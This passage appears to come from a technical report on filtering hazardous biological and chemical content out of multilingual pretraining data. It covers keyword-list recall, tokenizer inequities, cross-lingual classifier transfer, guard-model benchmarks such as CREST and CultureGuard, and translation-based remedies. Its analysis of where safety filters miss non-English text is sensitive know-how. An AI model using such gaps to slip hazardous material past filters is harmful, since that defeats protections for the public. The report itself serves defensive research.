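| 0.9 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 58% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 11% | 61% |

For a document with six relevant terms, cutting *q* from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces recall by about two fifths, and cutting it to 0.1 removes most of the remaining recall. The filter is much less likely to miss long documents. A full research paper with twenty relevant terms may well get flagged even if the list recognises few of them, whereas a forum post or a single page of instructions will probably pass. This is unfortunate, because a short set of instructions may be more useful to an attacker than a long paper.

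If a German document preserved a quarter of its English terms, as the sample from *Deep Ignorance* loosely suggests, *q* would be 0.25. The English list would then flag 47% of German documents with six relevant terms and 98% of those with twenty. These figures are only illustrative, because the sample gives rare and common terms equal weight, whereas common terms appear more often in real documents.

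Treating each term's match as independent is also a simplification. One Russian author may put every organism and reagent in Latin letters while another uses only Russian names, so matches tend to cluster in the same documents. If *q* were 0.6 in half of the documents and zero in the other half, the average would still be 0.3, but the filter would flag 48% of six-term documents instead of 58%. Clustering can also make the filter catch more documents. If *q* were 0.5 in a fifth of the documents and zero in the rest, the average would be 0.1, and the filter would flag 18% instead of 11%.

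Repeating a term may not help either. A Russian paper might mention *Bacillus anthracis* fifty times, but a program that counts distinct terms would count it only once.

A developer could require just one match in languages where the list is weak. For a document with six terms, this would raise the chance of a flag from 58% to 88% at *q* = 0.3, and from 11% to 47% at *q* = 0.1. It would also flag far more harmless documents, which is tolerable only if a good classifier checks the flagged documents afterwards.

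### Searching the Apertus data for chemical names

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues provide some evidence of how much relevant vocabulary a multilingual corpus contains outside English. Their index covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in the Apertus training data. They searched it for 17 chemical names from a book on chemical warfare agents, in English and in seven languages that they considered likely to be used in Switzerland.

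| Language | Hits for the 17 chemical names (millions) |
|---|---|
| English | 2.96 |
| German | 0.58 |
| Italian | 0.23 |
| Spanish | 0.22 |
| Portuguese | 0.22 |
| French | 0.12 |
| Dutch | 0.12 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 0.04 |

Common industrial chemicals dominate these totals. Glycerine, an ingredient of soap and cough syrup, and nitric acid are among the most frequent names. Most pages that mention them have nothing to do with weapons, so the table doesn't show millions of hazardous documents. More importantly, Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found that rare names with a clear connection to chemical weapons also appear in substantial numbers outside English, and they conclude that developers need to curate training data in many languages. A page that contains such a name could still be a history of the First World War or a safety notice.

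The division by language is also less certain than it looks. The paper does not say whether the chemical names were translated, but the totals suggest that they were, and that the European languages were searched together. Glycerine is "glicerina" in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and the totals for those three languages are almost identical. Without its accent, the French "glycérine" is the same as the Dutch "glycerine", and those two totals are identical. This would be a strange coincidence if each search had covered only pages in its own language, because the amounts of text are very different. The dataset card for epfml's *FineWeb2-embedded*, an annotated version of FineWeb-2, counts 406 million Spanish pages but 190 million Portuguese ones, and 333 million French pages but 134 million Dutch ones. If the searches did overlap, some pages are counted two or three times, and adding up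 the non-English hits does not give a reliable total.

All eight languages use the Latin alphabet, although Serbo-Croatian also uses Cyrillic. The chemical search did not include Russian, Chinese or Arabic, so it does not show how much of this vocabulary occurs in the scripts where an English keyword list is weakest.

### Unequal lists and false matches

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues also searched for obscene words, using a public list that developers have often applied to training data. It has 403 terms in English, 168 in Italian, 91 in French, 66 in German, 38 in Arabic, 31 in Thai, 22 in Kabyle and 14 in Filipino. They conclude from the hits that harmful content is scarcer in low-resource languages, as they had expected. This is probably true simply because there is less text, but a search with 14 words will also find less than one with 403, so the hits alone are not enough to separate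 the two explanations.

The list's origins help to explain the imbalance. Shutterstock, a picture library, created *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* to keep bad words out of its search suggestions, and in the introduction it asks for additions, "particularly in non-English languages". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the developers of C4, an English training corpus, used a list of this kind to remove every page containing any of its words.

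Newer lists are longer, but their length still varies widely by language. *LDNOOBW V2* has 12,996 entries for English, 165 for Filipino and 31 for Kabyle. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) used another multilingual list to rewrite offensive sentences, and that list has only 133 entries for Hindi, one of the world's most widely spoken languages. Length is a poor guide to coverage, however. *LDNOOBW V2* has 12,639 entries for Polish and only 343 for Czech, but the Polish file includes grammatical variants of the same words. A developer comparing keyword lists for a hazard filter would do better to count the concepts each list covers.

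More hits do not always mean better coverage. In the Apertus search, the French list produced 202.5 million hits, while the Italian list produced 18.5 million and the German list 14.9 million. Three short entries account for 189.6 million of the French hits: "con" (a vulgar word for an idiot), "péter" (to fart) and "bitte" (slang for penis). Altemir Mariñas and colleagues say the most frequent hits are general words that people need to discuss important topics. That is a fair explanation for "sex", the most common English hit, but hardly for these three French words.

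Ordinary words in other languages explain them much better. "Con" means "with" in both Spanish and Italian, and "bitte" is German for "please". Once the program removes the accent, "péter" becomes the name Peter. Without these three entries, the French total is 12.9 million, close to the German and Italian totals.

The size of the corpus also suggests that many of the hits were not on French pages. The index covers about a third of the French pages in FineWeb-2, or some 111 million by epfml's count. If every hit were on a French page, the average page would contain 1.7 of the three words. The training data includes up to eight copies of some high-quality pages, which could lower this average, but hardly to a believable level. The paper also reports performance for the European part of FineWeb-2 as one collection, whereas Altemir Marinas and colleagues kept a separate index for each language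 in their earlier report. This doesn't prove where the hits came from, but by far the most likely explanation is a search of Spanish, Italian and German pages with French keywords.

French is probably not the only language with this problem. The 37 Esperanto terms got 3.1 million hits, though Esperanto has very few native speakers, while the 38 Arabic terms got 1.7 million. One of the three most common Esperanto hits is "fik", which is also the ordinary Danish word for "got". One of the most common German hits is "fick", which means the same in Swedish.

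Keywords can also flag harmless text in their own language. *MuTox* (2024), a study of offensive speech, found that only 59 of the 110 English list entries that occurred in its data had a precision above 40%, as did 110 of the 187 Spanish entries. Patterns that allow for several spellings can match unrelated text too. An early Czech pattern by Markov and colleagues for "virus" followed by "corona" was so permissive that it matched the English phrase "environmental pest control".

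Running each keyword list only on text labelled as its language would prevent many of these false matches, but it would bring back the labelling errors and miss English terms in other languages' text. Markov and colleagues therefore recommend searching each language with its own patterns and the English ones, but not with many languages' patterns at once. *LDNOOBW V2* leaves any word in its English file out of the other files, and keeps doubtful international words in a separate file. This avoids duplicates, but a developer who ran only the Spanish file on Spanish text would miss every offensive word that Spanish shares with English.

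## Classifiers trained on English and the encoders beneath them

A classifier can recognise a hazardous document that contains no listed term, because its score depends on the text as a whole. A tokenizer cuts the document into tokens, an encoder turns the tokens into a vector, and a small final layer turns the vector into the score that the filter compares with its threshold. If the tokenizer and encoder work well only in English, a Russian or Telugu document still gets a score, but that score may indicate very little about whether the document is hazardous.

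### How tokenizers break up unfamiliar scripts

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) describes ModernBERT, the encoder that O'Brien and colleagues used for their classifier. Its tokenizer has a vocabulary of 50,368 tokens and uses byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, adding each new piece to the vocabulary until it is full. If the sample is mostly English, most of the new pieces are parts of English words. A common English word soon becomes a single token, while a two-byte Cyrillic letter may stay in two pieces.

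*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the four-letter Bulgarian word "защо" ("why") into six tokens but has a single token for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", a string that probably comes from the software behind an online shop.

OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) lists how many tokens an older and a newer tokenizer use for a harmless greeting introducing the model.

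| Language | Tokens, older tokenizer | Tokens, newer tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| German | 34 | 29 |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 |
| Russian | 39 | 23 |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 |

The Telugu greeting needs almost six times as many tokens as the English one with the older tokenizer, but fewer than twice as many with the newer one, so developers can close most of the gap if they want to. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* did not try to, because it dealt only with English.

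*Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compared seven tokenizers on 100 languages. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the average Hindi word into 7.5 tokens, which average 1.7 bytes each. A letter in Devanagari, the Hindi script, takes three bytes, so the average token is smaller than a letter. The tokenizer of Gemma 3, a recent Google model, averages 9.3 bytes per token on Hindi. Gubler warns against comparing bytes per token between languages, because scripts need different numbers of bytes per letter, but the two Hindi figures can be compared with each other.

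English-heavy samples do not fully explain why token counts differ between languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that the counts still vary widely when the tokenizers have equal amounts of training text and equally large vocabularies. One possible reason is that most tokenizers never join pieces across a space, and languages differ in how many spaces they use to express the same thing.

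### Less text in each window

ModernBERT can take in 8,192 tokens at once (its window), or roughly 6,000 English words. Petrov and colleagues measured how many more tokens other languages need for the same content, using 2,000 sentences that people translated from English into 200 languages. The first column of figures below is for RoBERTa, an English encoder with a vocabulary about as large as ModernBERT's. The second is for XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), a multilingual encoder. The last column divides 6,000 words by the RoBERTa figure, assuming ModernBERT's tokenizer behaves similarly to RoBERTa's.

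| Language | Tokens relative to English, RoBERTa | Tokens relative to English, XLM-R | Content of an 8,192-token window, in English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6,000 |
| Italian | 2.01 | 1.19 | 3,000 |
| Chinese | 3.21 | 0.97 | 1,900 |
| Arabic | 4.40 | 1.18 | 1,400 |
| Bulgarian | 5.51 | 1.16 | 1,100 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 18.76 | 4.43 | 300 |

A filter that processed only the first window would miss most of a long Bulgarian paper. The chunking in *Deep Ignorance* avoids this, but a paper that fits into one chunk in English needs six in Bulgarian, so scanning it takes several times as much compute. The risk of a false alarm also rises, because one high-scoring chunk is enough to remove the document. If each harmless chunk had a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, the filter would remove 2% of harmless English papers of this length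 and 11% of their Bulgarian translations.

The encoder also has less context. In two thirds of ModernBERT's layers, each token draws information only from a band of 128 neighbouring tokens. That is about 100 words in English, but it would cover the equivalent of only about 18 English words in Bulgarian and about five in Shan. The remaining layers connect the whole window, but they must do more of the processing if the other layers have barely combined the tokens into words.

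### Scores for unfamiliar text

An encoder like ModernBERT learns by predicting hidden tokens in a text from the rest of the tokens. Through this training, the vectors of frequent tokens come to reflect what those tokens mean in context. The encoder learns little about tokens that rarely appear in the training text, such as a fragment of a Telugu letter.

Warner and colleagues trained ModernBERT on 2 trillion tokens of "primarily English" data. They name this as a major limitation and say the model is "not directly applicable to other languages", perhaps least of all to low-resource ones. The data may still include a little text in other languages, which can be enough for a model to learn something. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. German and French also share many technical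 words with English, such as "virus" and "toxin", so an English classifier may well get some signal from a German paper, but it would get much less from one in Russian or Telugu.

The classifier's English examples taught it only what hazardous and harmless English looks like. They don't determine how it scores a document whose vector is unlike any of theirs. The final layer still gives that document a score, which may be very high or very low whether or not the text is hazardous.

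The direction of such errors is hard to predict. If the encoder extracts little from Telugu text, it may produce similar vectors for different Telugu documents, and the classifier will then give them similar scores. The filter would delete nearly all Telugu text if those scores were above the threshold of 0.0105, and keep nearly all of it if they were below. Its recall on Telugu could therefore be close to 100% or close to zero, but the classifier would not have recognised any hazards in either case.

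English fragments, Latin species names and formulas in a Russian document give an English-trained classifier some signal. A two-stage filter with an English keyword list sends the classifier only documents that contain such fragments, so the classifier may do better on them than on Russian text in general. But the fragments may not show whether a document is dangerous, since a Russian vaccination leaflet and a laboratory protocol can both name *Bacillus anthracis*.

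A fastText classifier, like the one Chen and colleagues tried, averages learned vectors as the language labellers do, but its vectors are for whole words, so it ignores any word that never occurred in its training examples. If a Russian page of 400 words contains six words in Latin letters, the page's score depends almost entirely on those six. Pairs of neighbouring words can add some noise, because fastText stores them in a fixed number of slots, and an unfamiliar pair may share a slot with an English one. Some versions of fastText also learn from sequences of letters, which helps with unfamiliar endings but doesn't connect "вирус" with "virus".

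Adapting an English encoder to another language can mean training a new model. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) keeps ModernBERT's design but pretrains its models from scratch on Polish text with Polish tokenizers. Doing this for dozens of languages would be expensive, and each encoder would need its own labelled examples of hazardous text.

### How English labels can work in other languages

A multilingual encoder offers a solution that needs fewer resources. XLM-R, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues used in the Apertus toxicity filter, learned from unlabelled text in 100 languages, using one tokenizer and one set of weights for all of them. Names, numbers, formulas and borrowed words appear in many of these languages, and the encoder can often use what it has learned from one language where it has learned less about another. As a result, a Russian text tends to get a vector close to that of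 an English text about the same thing.

A classifier trained on English vectors learns which region of the vector space contains hazardous documents. Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a hazardous document in another language, such as Russian, lands in that region and gets a high score, even though the classifier was never trained on a Russian example.

Vectors from different languages match only approximately, and a little algebra shows why this matters. Take a classifier with a single final layer. It multiplies the document's vector *v* by a list of learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b*. The result, *s* = *w*·*v* + *b*, is the log-odds of the document being hazardous, and a standard formula converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose that translating a document changes its vector by *d* + *e*, where *d* is the same for every document in the new language and *e* differs from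 one document to the next. The new log-odds are then

*s*(translation) = *s*(original) + *w*·*d* + *w*·*e*

The term *w*·*d* moves all scores in the language up or down together. If it equals −2, a document that would have scored 0.98 in English scores 0.87, and one that would have scored 0.50 scores 0.12. A filter with a threshold of 0.939 would then miss the first document, while one with a threshold of 0.0105 would still remove both. A very low threshold thus gives some protection against such a drop, and a developer could also correct it by lowering the threshold for that language. No threshold can correct *w*·*e*, because that term changes the order of the documents and places some harmless ones above hazardous ones.

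### What weakens the transfer

Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained *mmBERT*, a newer multilingual encoder with ModernBERT's design and a tokenizer from Google's Gemma 2. It covers 1,833 languages and has a window of 8,192 tokens. XLM-R's window is 512 tokens, which holds fewer than 400 English words.

One test of the mmBERT models was XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models are trained on English examples and then tested in other languages. The larger mmBERT model got 85.9% right in English, 79.6% in German, 77.7% in Chinese, 77.0% in Russian, 74.5% in Arabic and 71.1% in Hindi. Transfer clearly works, since guessing would score 33%, but the error rate in Hindi was twice that in English, even though Hindi, like the other languages listed here, has plenty of text on the web.

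Languages with little text are harder. Marone and colleagues added more than 1,700 small languages only in the last 100 billion of about 3 trillion training tokens. They tested the encoder on questions about a passage in two of these languages, again after training on English examples only. The F1 score (here a measure of overlap with the correct answer) was 12.1 points higher in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, and 15.4 points higher in Faroese than for a version never trained on the small languages. The percentage increases they report imply that the score rose from about 18 to about 30 in Tigrinya and from about 59 to about 75 in Faroese. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but Faroese also uses Latin letters and is closely related to Icelandic, which the encoder had already been trained on, and Marone and colleagues think that such relatives help an encoder learn a new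 language.

Capacity also matters, because all languages share a limited number of parameters. The larger mmBERT model has 307 million, but 197 million form the table of token vectors, which has to cover many scripts. That leaves 110 million for everything else, the same as in the smaller ModernBERT. Covering fewer languages doesn't by itself solve this. EuroBERT, an encoder trained on only 15 languages including Hindi, scored 60.6% on XNLI in Hindi, more than ten points below mmBERT.

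A developer who switched to a multilingual encoder would lose little performance in English. On GLUE, a collection of English tests, the larger mmBERT model averaged 86.3 and the comparable ModernBERT 87.4. XLM-R averaged 83.3, which may partly explain why developers have preferred English encoders until recently.

General tests may overstate how well these encoders would handle hazardous text, because such text is technical. The collections of scientific papers in mmBERT's training data are in English, so it must have learned most of its Russian or Hindi scientific vocabulary from ordinary web pages and Wikipedia. Even in English, an encoder that suits the subject can beat a larger general one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares classifiers that mark the medical tokens in a document. On educational web pages, a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, with 395 million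 parameters, reached an F1 of 0.812, while one built on a specially trained model with 224 million parameters reached 0.894. Half of the smaller model's training text came from PubMed, an archive of biomedical papers, but replacing general text with PubMed text was only one of several changes and accounted for little of the gain by itself.

### CREST: thirteen languages standing in for a hundred

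The fullest test of transfer to low-resource languages comes from chat moderation. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) describes a classifier from the company Repello AI that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. It covers subjects including violence, hate, self-harm and illegal weapons, and most of its inputs are much shorter than a scientific paper.

To choose their training languages, Bansal and Mishra translated a set of test prompts into 100 languages, ran the translations through XLM-R and averaged the vectors for each language. They then used an algorithm to sort the languages into eight groups with similar averages. They picked one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 in all, including English, Russian, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the 12 languages other than English and trained two versions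 of XLM-R on the result, one with 279 million parameters and one with 560 million.

They tested both versions on machine translations of six English test sets into 11 languages that were not among the 13. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for English and six of these languages. Aegis is the only test set from the same source as the training examples.

| Language | Smaller model, average of six tests | Larger model, average of six tests | Smaller model, Aegis | Larger model, Aegis |
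|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.7 | 86.3 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| Javanese | 85.7 | 86.3 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Marathi | 83.4 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| Galician | 82.9 | 86.1 | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| Hausa | 79.1 | 83.9 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
| Icelandic | 78.5 | 82.6 | 75.5 | 78.0 |
| Thai | 77.7 | 84.7 | 78.0 | 79.8 |

On average, the smaller model does 4.6 points worse in Hausa than in English and 6.0 points worse in Thai. For the larger model, the gaps are only 2.5 and 1.6 points, which fits the idea that limited model capacity is part of the problem.

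But the averages probably overstate performance in low-resource languages. At least two of the six sets, HarmBench and StrongReject, consist entirely of harmful requests. A classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on them, so a model that flags too much text in a language scores higher there. This may be why the smaller model seems to do better in Javanese than in English. On Aegis, which contains both safe and unsafe examples, both models score higher in English than in any of the 11 other languages. Even the larger model scores 6.9 points lower in Hausa than in English and 5.4 points lower in Thai.

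F1 also makes some of the losses look smaller than they are. When every item is harmful, as in HarmBench, precision is 100% and recall is F1/(2 − F1). The smaller model's F1 on HarmBench is 80.9% in English and 70.9% in Thai, so it caught 68% of the harmful requests in English and 55% in Thai. The larger model caught 77% in both languages.

Bansal and Mishra find that languages in Latin script have steadier results, and they blame Icelandic's low scores on its many word forms, which the tokenizer breaks into fragments. But script can't be the whole explanation, because Hausa uses Latin letters in these tests and does badly, while Marathi, in Devanagari, does about as well as Galician.

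In a separate experiment, they trained models on one language at a time and tested them on 15 languages of the Indian group. The average F1 was 85.6% for the model trained on Hindi, 84.8% for Kannada and 78.0% for Sindhi, which has the least text of the three. But when tested on Sindhi, the Hindi model scored 86.1%, slightly higher than the Sindhi model's 85.6%. On Assamese, the Hindi model scored 83.9%, slightly lower than the 84.7% of a model trained on Assamese. For some low-resource languages, then, training examples in a larger related language may work about as well as machine-translated examples in the language itself.

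Distance between languages had a fairly small effect. On six Indian languages, a model trained on Chinese scored 82.7%, one trained on Hindi scored 86.3%, and one trained on both scored 87.6%. These results are encouraging for developers who have hazardous examples in only one or two languages, although these test sets are also biased towards harmful items.

Performance on naturally collected text is less reassuring. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set with safety labels that reflect local norms, the smaller model's F1 was 69.4% and the larger one's was 56.8%. Bansal and Mishra see this as a sign that training and testing on machine translations hides weaknesses. The subject matter may explain the low scores as much as the language does, because WalledGuard, an English-only moderation model, scored 67.4% on the same set. Local norms also matter much less when judging whether a text explains how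 to grow a pathogen. The two models did better on IndicSafe, another naturally collected set, where they scored 80.5% and 81.8%.

### Quality filtering on real web pages

Quality filtering provides evidence from real pretraining documents. A quality filter keeps informative, well-written pages and discards the rest. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) built such filters for FineWeb-2 in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*.

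For each language, they collected up to 80,000 good examples, such as exam questions and answers to users' instructions, and an equal number of random web pages as bad examples. One method trained a fastText classifier on these examples. Another, like the Apertus filter, trained a small neural network on XLM-R vectors. A third trained no classifier and measured how close a page's XLM-R vector was to those of the good examples.

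They then trained 1-billion-parameter language models on the filtered Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish text and ranked the methods by the models' results on a range of tests. A lower rank is better.

| Method (with the larger set of examples) | Average rank |
|---|---|
| XLM-R vectors with a trained classifier | 4.35 |
| fastText classifier | 7.17 |
| No quality filter beyond FineWeb-2's own rules | 8.72 |
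| XLM-R vectors, closeness to good examples | 8.79 |

A multilingual encoder can therefore support a useful filter on real pages in several scripts, but similar vectors alone are not enough, since the closeness method did no better than leaving the corpus as it was. The fastText result shows that a word-based classifier can also work outside English if it is trained on examples in the target language.

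Messmer and colleagues deliberately trained a separate classifier for each language, so their work did not test transfer from English. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) relies more on what languages have in common, using small classifiers that take multilingual vectors as input and are trained on labels generated by larger models. In 13 European languages, these classifiers selected better training data than FineWeb-2's rules. The distribution of their scores varied with the model that generated the labels, so a threshold chosen for one classifier would not suit another.

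Both works judge a filter by the quality of the pages it keeps, whereas a hazard filter has to catch nearly all the hazardous pages. Messmer and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pages in Chinese, German and French. Such a filter can discard thousands of good pages and still produce an excellent corpus, but a hazard filter that missed the same share of hazardous pages would have failed.

Messmer and colleagues computed each vector from the first 512 tokens of a page, assuming that the beginning represents the rest. A hazard filter that did the same could miss a dangerous procedure in the methods section of a long paper, which would lie well beyond that point. When they took their examples only from a collection of exam questions whose German part was mostly driving-test questions, the resulting filter was worse than no filter. Poorly chosen seed documents in a single language could do similar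 damage to a hazard filter, and a developer who doesn't know the language might not notice.

### Asking a large model

Chen and colleagues got the highest accuracy on their synthetic documents by prompting a large model with a written definition of harmful content. The definition can stay in English, and a developer can change it without labelling new examples.

The nearest evidence on low-resource languages comes from a Faroese test that Marone and colleagues used for mmBERT, in which models answer questions by finding the answers in a passage. mmBERT scored about 76, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.8 and OpenAI's o3 scored 67.7. A specially trained encoder can therefore beat a much larger prompted model in a low-resource language, though the test did not measure how well models spot hazards. Some of the difference may come from the form of the answers, because mmBERT had been trained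 to copy short answers from a text. Both large models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Cost is a more definite obstacle. Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes roughly six. If a developer scans a corpus of *D* tokens with a model of *M* parameters and then trains a model of *N* parameters on all of it, the cost of scanning relative to training is

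2*MD* / 6*ND* = *M* / 3*N*

For the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, scanning all the training data with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 3.4 times as much compute as the training, while scanning it with ModernBERT-Large would add about 2%. For a developer training a 70-billion-parameter model, a scanner of the same size would add a third. These figures leave out the definition, which the scanner also has to process. A 1,000-token definition triples the compute needed to check a 500-token page, unless the developer can reuse the definition's computation across pages.

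Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Scanning that many with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1.5 million hours on an H100, a chip common in AI data centres, at a sustained 400 trillion operations per second. Messmer and colleagues needed about 4,000 H100 hours to compute XLM-R vectors for all their documents in 20 languages, using only the first 512 tokens of each document. Their fastText filter needed no such chips.

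The usual compromise is to have a large model label a sample and then train a small classifier on those labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* calls it "prohibitively expensive" to run even a 9-billion-parameter model, with the extra components its method needed, over a whole corpus. To classify whole documents, the paper used Claude Sonnet 4 to label 128,000 of them as medical or not, then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.941 on educational web pages.

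The same procedure could work in other languages with a multilingual encoder, but the small classifier would learn the large model's labeling mistakes. Hazardous examples would also be scarce. If one page in a thousand were hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 Hausa pages would contain about ten, too few to train on. The developer would have to search for likely candidates first, and a search that relied on English keywords would find mainly pages that contain English.

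For the smallest languages, a developer could skip the small classifier and scan all the text with the large model. Outside the 110 largest languages in their data, Marone and colleagues had at most about 200 million tokens per language. Under the same assumptions as before, a 70-billion-parameter model could scan that much text in about 20 hours on a single H100. This would cost very little, but the large model is also most likely to misinterpret text in these languages.

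## Translating seeds, keyword lists and documents

A developer with a working English filter can use machine translation to extend it to other languages. They can translate the keyword list, translate the labelled seed documents and train a new classifier on them, or translate every incoming document into English and run the existing filter on the result. The amount of text to translate ranges from a few thousand phrases for a keyword list to trillions of tokens for all incoming documents.

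### Translating the keyword list

A machine translation program turns a list of English terms into a matching list in each language, which the filter then searches for as before. Translating the 6,178 terms in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $2.50 per language. This assumes that the terms average 20 characters, for a total of about 124,000, and uses Google's list price of $20 per million characters, as given in *Context-Aware Subtitle Translation on CPU* (2026). Checking the translations would cost more, because a biologist who spent a minute on each term would need about 100 hours per language.

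Existing sources already give the names of many terms in several languages. Medical Subject Headings, the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers, exists in more than a dozen languages. Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, lists names and alternative names for organisms and chemicals in many more. The Chemical Weapons Convention has six equally authoritative language versions and gives registry numbers for the substances it controls. The European Union publishes its export control list, which covers pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment, in all its official languages.

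These sources contain official names, which often differ from the ones people write. Medical Subject Headings lists "Vaccines, Inactivated", an index form that hardly ever occurs in a sentence. Control lists include agents and equipment but few of the everyday laboratory phrases that make up much of the *Deep Ignorance* list. For one of those phrases, "memory B cells", German immunologists use "B-Gedächtniszellen", "Gedächtnis-B-Zellen" and "Memory-B-Zellen", so a dictionary that gives only one translation leaves out the other two.

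A word on a list also has no context, so a translation program can choose the wrong meaning. The English "strain" is "Stamm" in German if it means a type of bacterium and "Zerrung" if it means a pulled muscle. Even a correct translation can make a poor keyword. Glanders, a disease of horses caused by a bacterium on the EU control list, is "Rotz" in German, which is also the ordinary word for snot. German vets also call it "Malleus", which is also the name of a bone in the ear. In Russian it is "сап", which is also the beginning of the word for "boot". The bacterium's Latin name, *Burkholderia mallei*, is more distinctive, but biologists adopted it only in the 1990s, so older papers use earlier names.

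O'Brien and colleagues would probably have excluded a keyword like "Rotz", because they kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the hazardous papers. A developer can't repeat that test in German without both hazardous and harmless German papers. One solution is to translate the English papers first and extract the keywords from the translations. The program then translates "strain" within a sentence about bacteria, and the extracted terms include some of the grammatical forms that a dictionary omits. They still won't include names that only native authors use.

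For small languages, the program may be unable to translate the words at all. *ChiKhaPo* (2025) tests how well language models translate single words in 2,746 languages, using up to 300 words in each. A developer could use it to find languages where a machine-translated list would be worthless, although such a small sample probably contains few technical terms.

### Translating the seed documents

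A classifier needs labelled examples, and a translated document can usually keep the label of the original. The developer translates the hazardous and harmless English examples, then uses them to train either a multilingual encoder or a separate classifier for each language.

Translation takes a moderate amount of computing because the developer translates the examples only once. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) describe translating 155 million English web documents into as many as 36 languages. One of their models, with 9 billion parameters, produced about 1,000 tokens per second on an A100, an older AI chip. If the 198,184 labelled documents in *Deep Ignorance* averaged 2,000 tokens, translating them at that speed would take about 110 chip-hours per language.

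### CultureGuard

In *CultureGuard*, a paper on chat moderation, Joshi, Paul and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) wanted to adapt English safety examples to other cultures as well as translate them. They started from the same examples that Bansal and Mishra had machine-translated for CREST.

A language model first picked out examples tied to a particular culture, such as a joke about an ethnic group. A second model rewrote them for each target culture while they were still in English, changing names, places, food and festivals. Four models then voted on whether each rewritten example was safe, and Joshi and colleagues kept it only if a majority agreed with the original label.

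They then used Google Translate to put the examples into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. They translated each result back into English, had an English guard model (a classifier that checks a chatbot's inputs or outputs) label both the original and the back-translation, and discarded the example if the labels differed. They also had another model rate the translations for qualities such as accuracy and terminology, and dropped any that scored below 3.5 out of 5. The final dataset, which includes some added prompts designed to trick chatbots, has 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English.

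Joshi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter guard model on this dataset. Its F1 averaged 84.17 across eight sets of results, compared with 64.22 for an English predecessor built on the same base model and 83.10 for PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model with about three times as much training data. They describe these as gains of 31% and 1.3%, which are relative figures equivalent to about 20 points and 1 point of F1.

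Most of the gain over the predecessor came from translation. A version trained on translated and filtered examples, without the cultural rewriting, scored 81.69, and the rewriting added about one point. This is encouraging for hazard filters, which depend less on local norms.

Joshi and colleagues also report recall, the share of harmful prompts a model catches, for some tests. The table shows recall for three of the models on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests.

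| Language | English predecessor | Translated and filtered examples only | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Arabic | 43.5% | 86.0% | 89.2% |
| Chinese | 54.9% | 86.4% | 92.7% |
| Thai | 46.4% | 87.0% | 91.1% |

The translated examples closed most of the gap with English. But Arabic recall on XSafety, another multilingual test, rose only from 14% to 41% with translated examples, and reached 50% with the final model.

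A developer may not need to translate the seeds into every language. Joshi and colleagues also trained models on different numbers of languages and tested each model on 17 languages. The average F1 on prompts was 79.1 with two training languages, 84.3 with four and 85.3 with twelve.

Long technical passages are harder to translate than chat messages, at least for small models. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to translate cybersecurity texts into Spanish. In passages longer than 2,000 characters, the model mistranslated roughly 5–10% of the highly technical text, while shorter passages showed no visible loss.

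Many such errors would do little harm in a seed document. If a translation names the wrong reagent, the document is still recognisably a laboratory protocol. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that an example with a slightly changed meaning is still useful if its safety label is right. A consistent error is worse because the classifier learns it, as when a program always translates "glanders" with a word that no vet uses.

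Quality checks can catch some of these errors, but they get weaker in smaller languages. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from NVIDIA and the research group AI4Bharat, describes translating English web text into 22 Indian languages. For the twelve larger languages, a model judged each translation and rewrote the rejected ones. For eight others, it judged the translations but did not rewrite any. Santali and Manipuri needed separate pipelines.

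### How translated text differs from native text

Even an accurate translation differs from what a native author would write. Machine translations tend to use a narrower vocabulary and fewer idioms, and to copy sentence structures from the original. Linguists call this "translationese".

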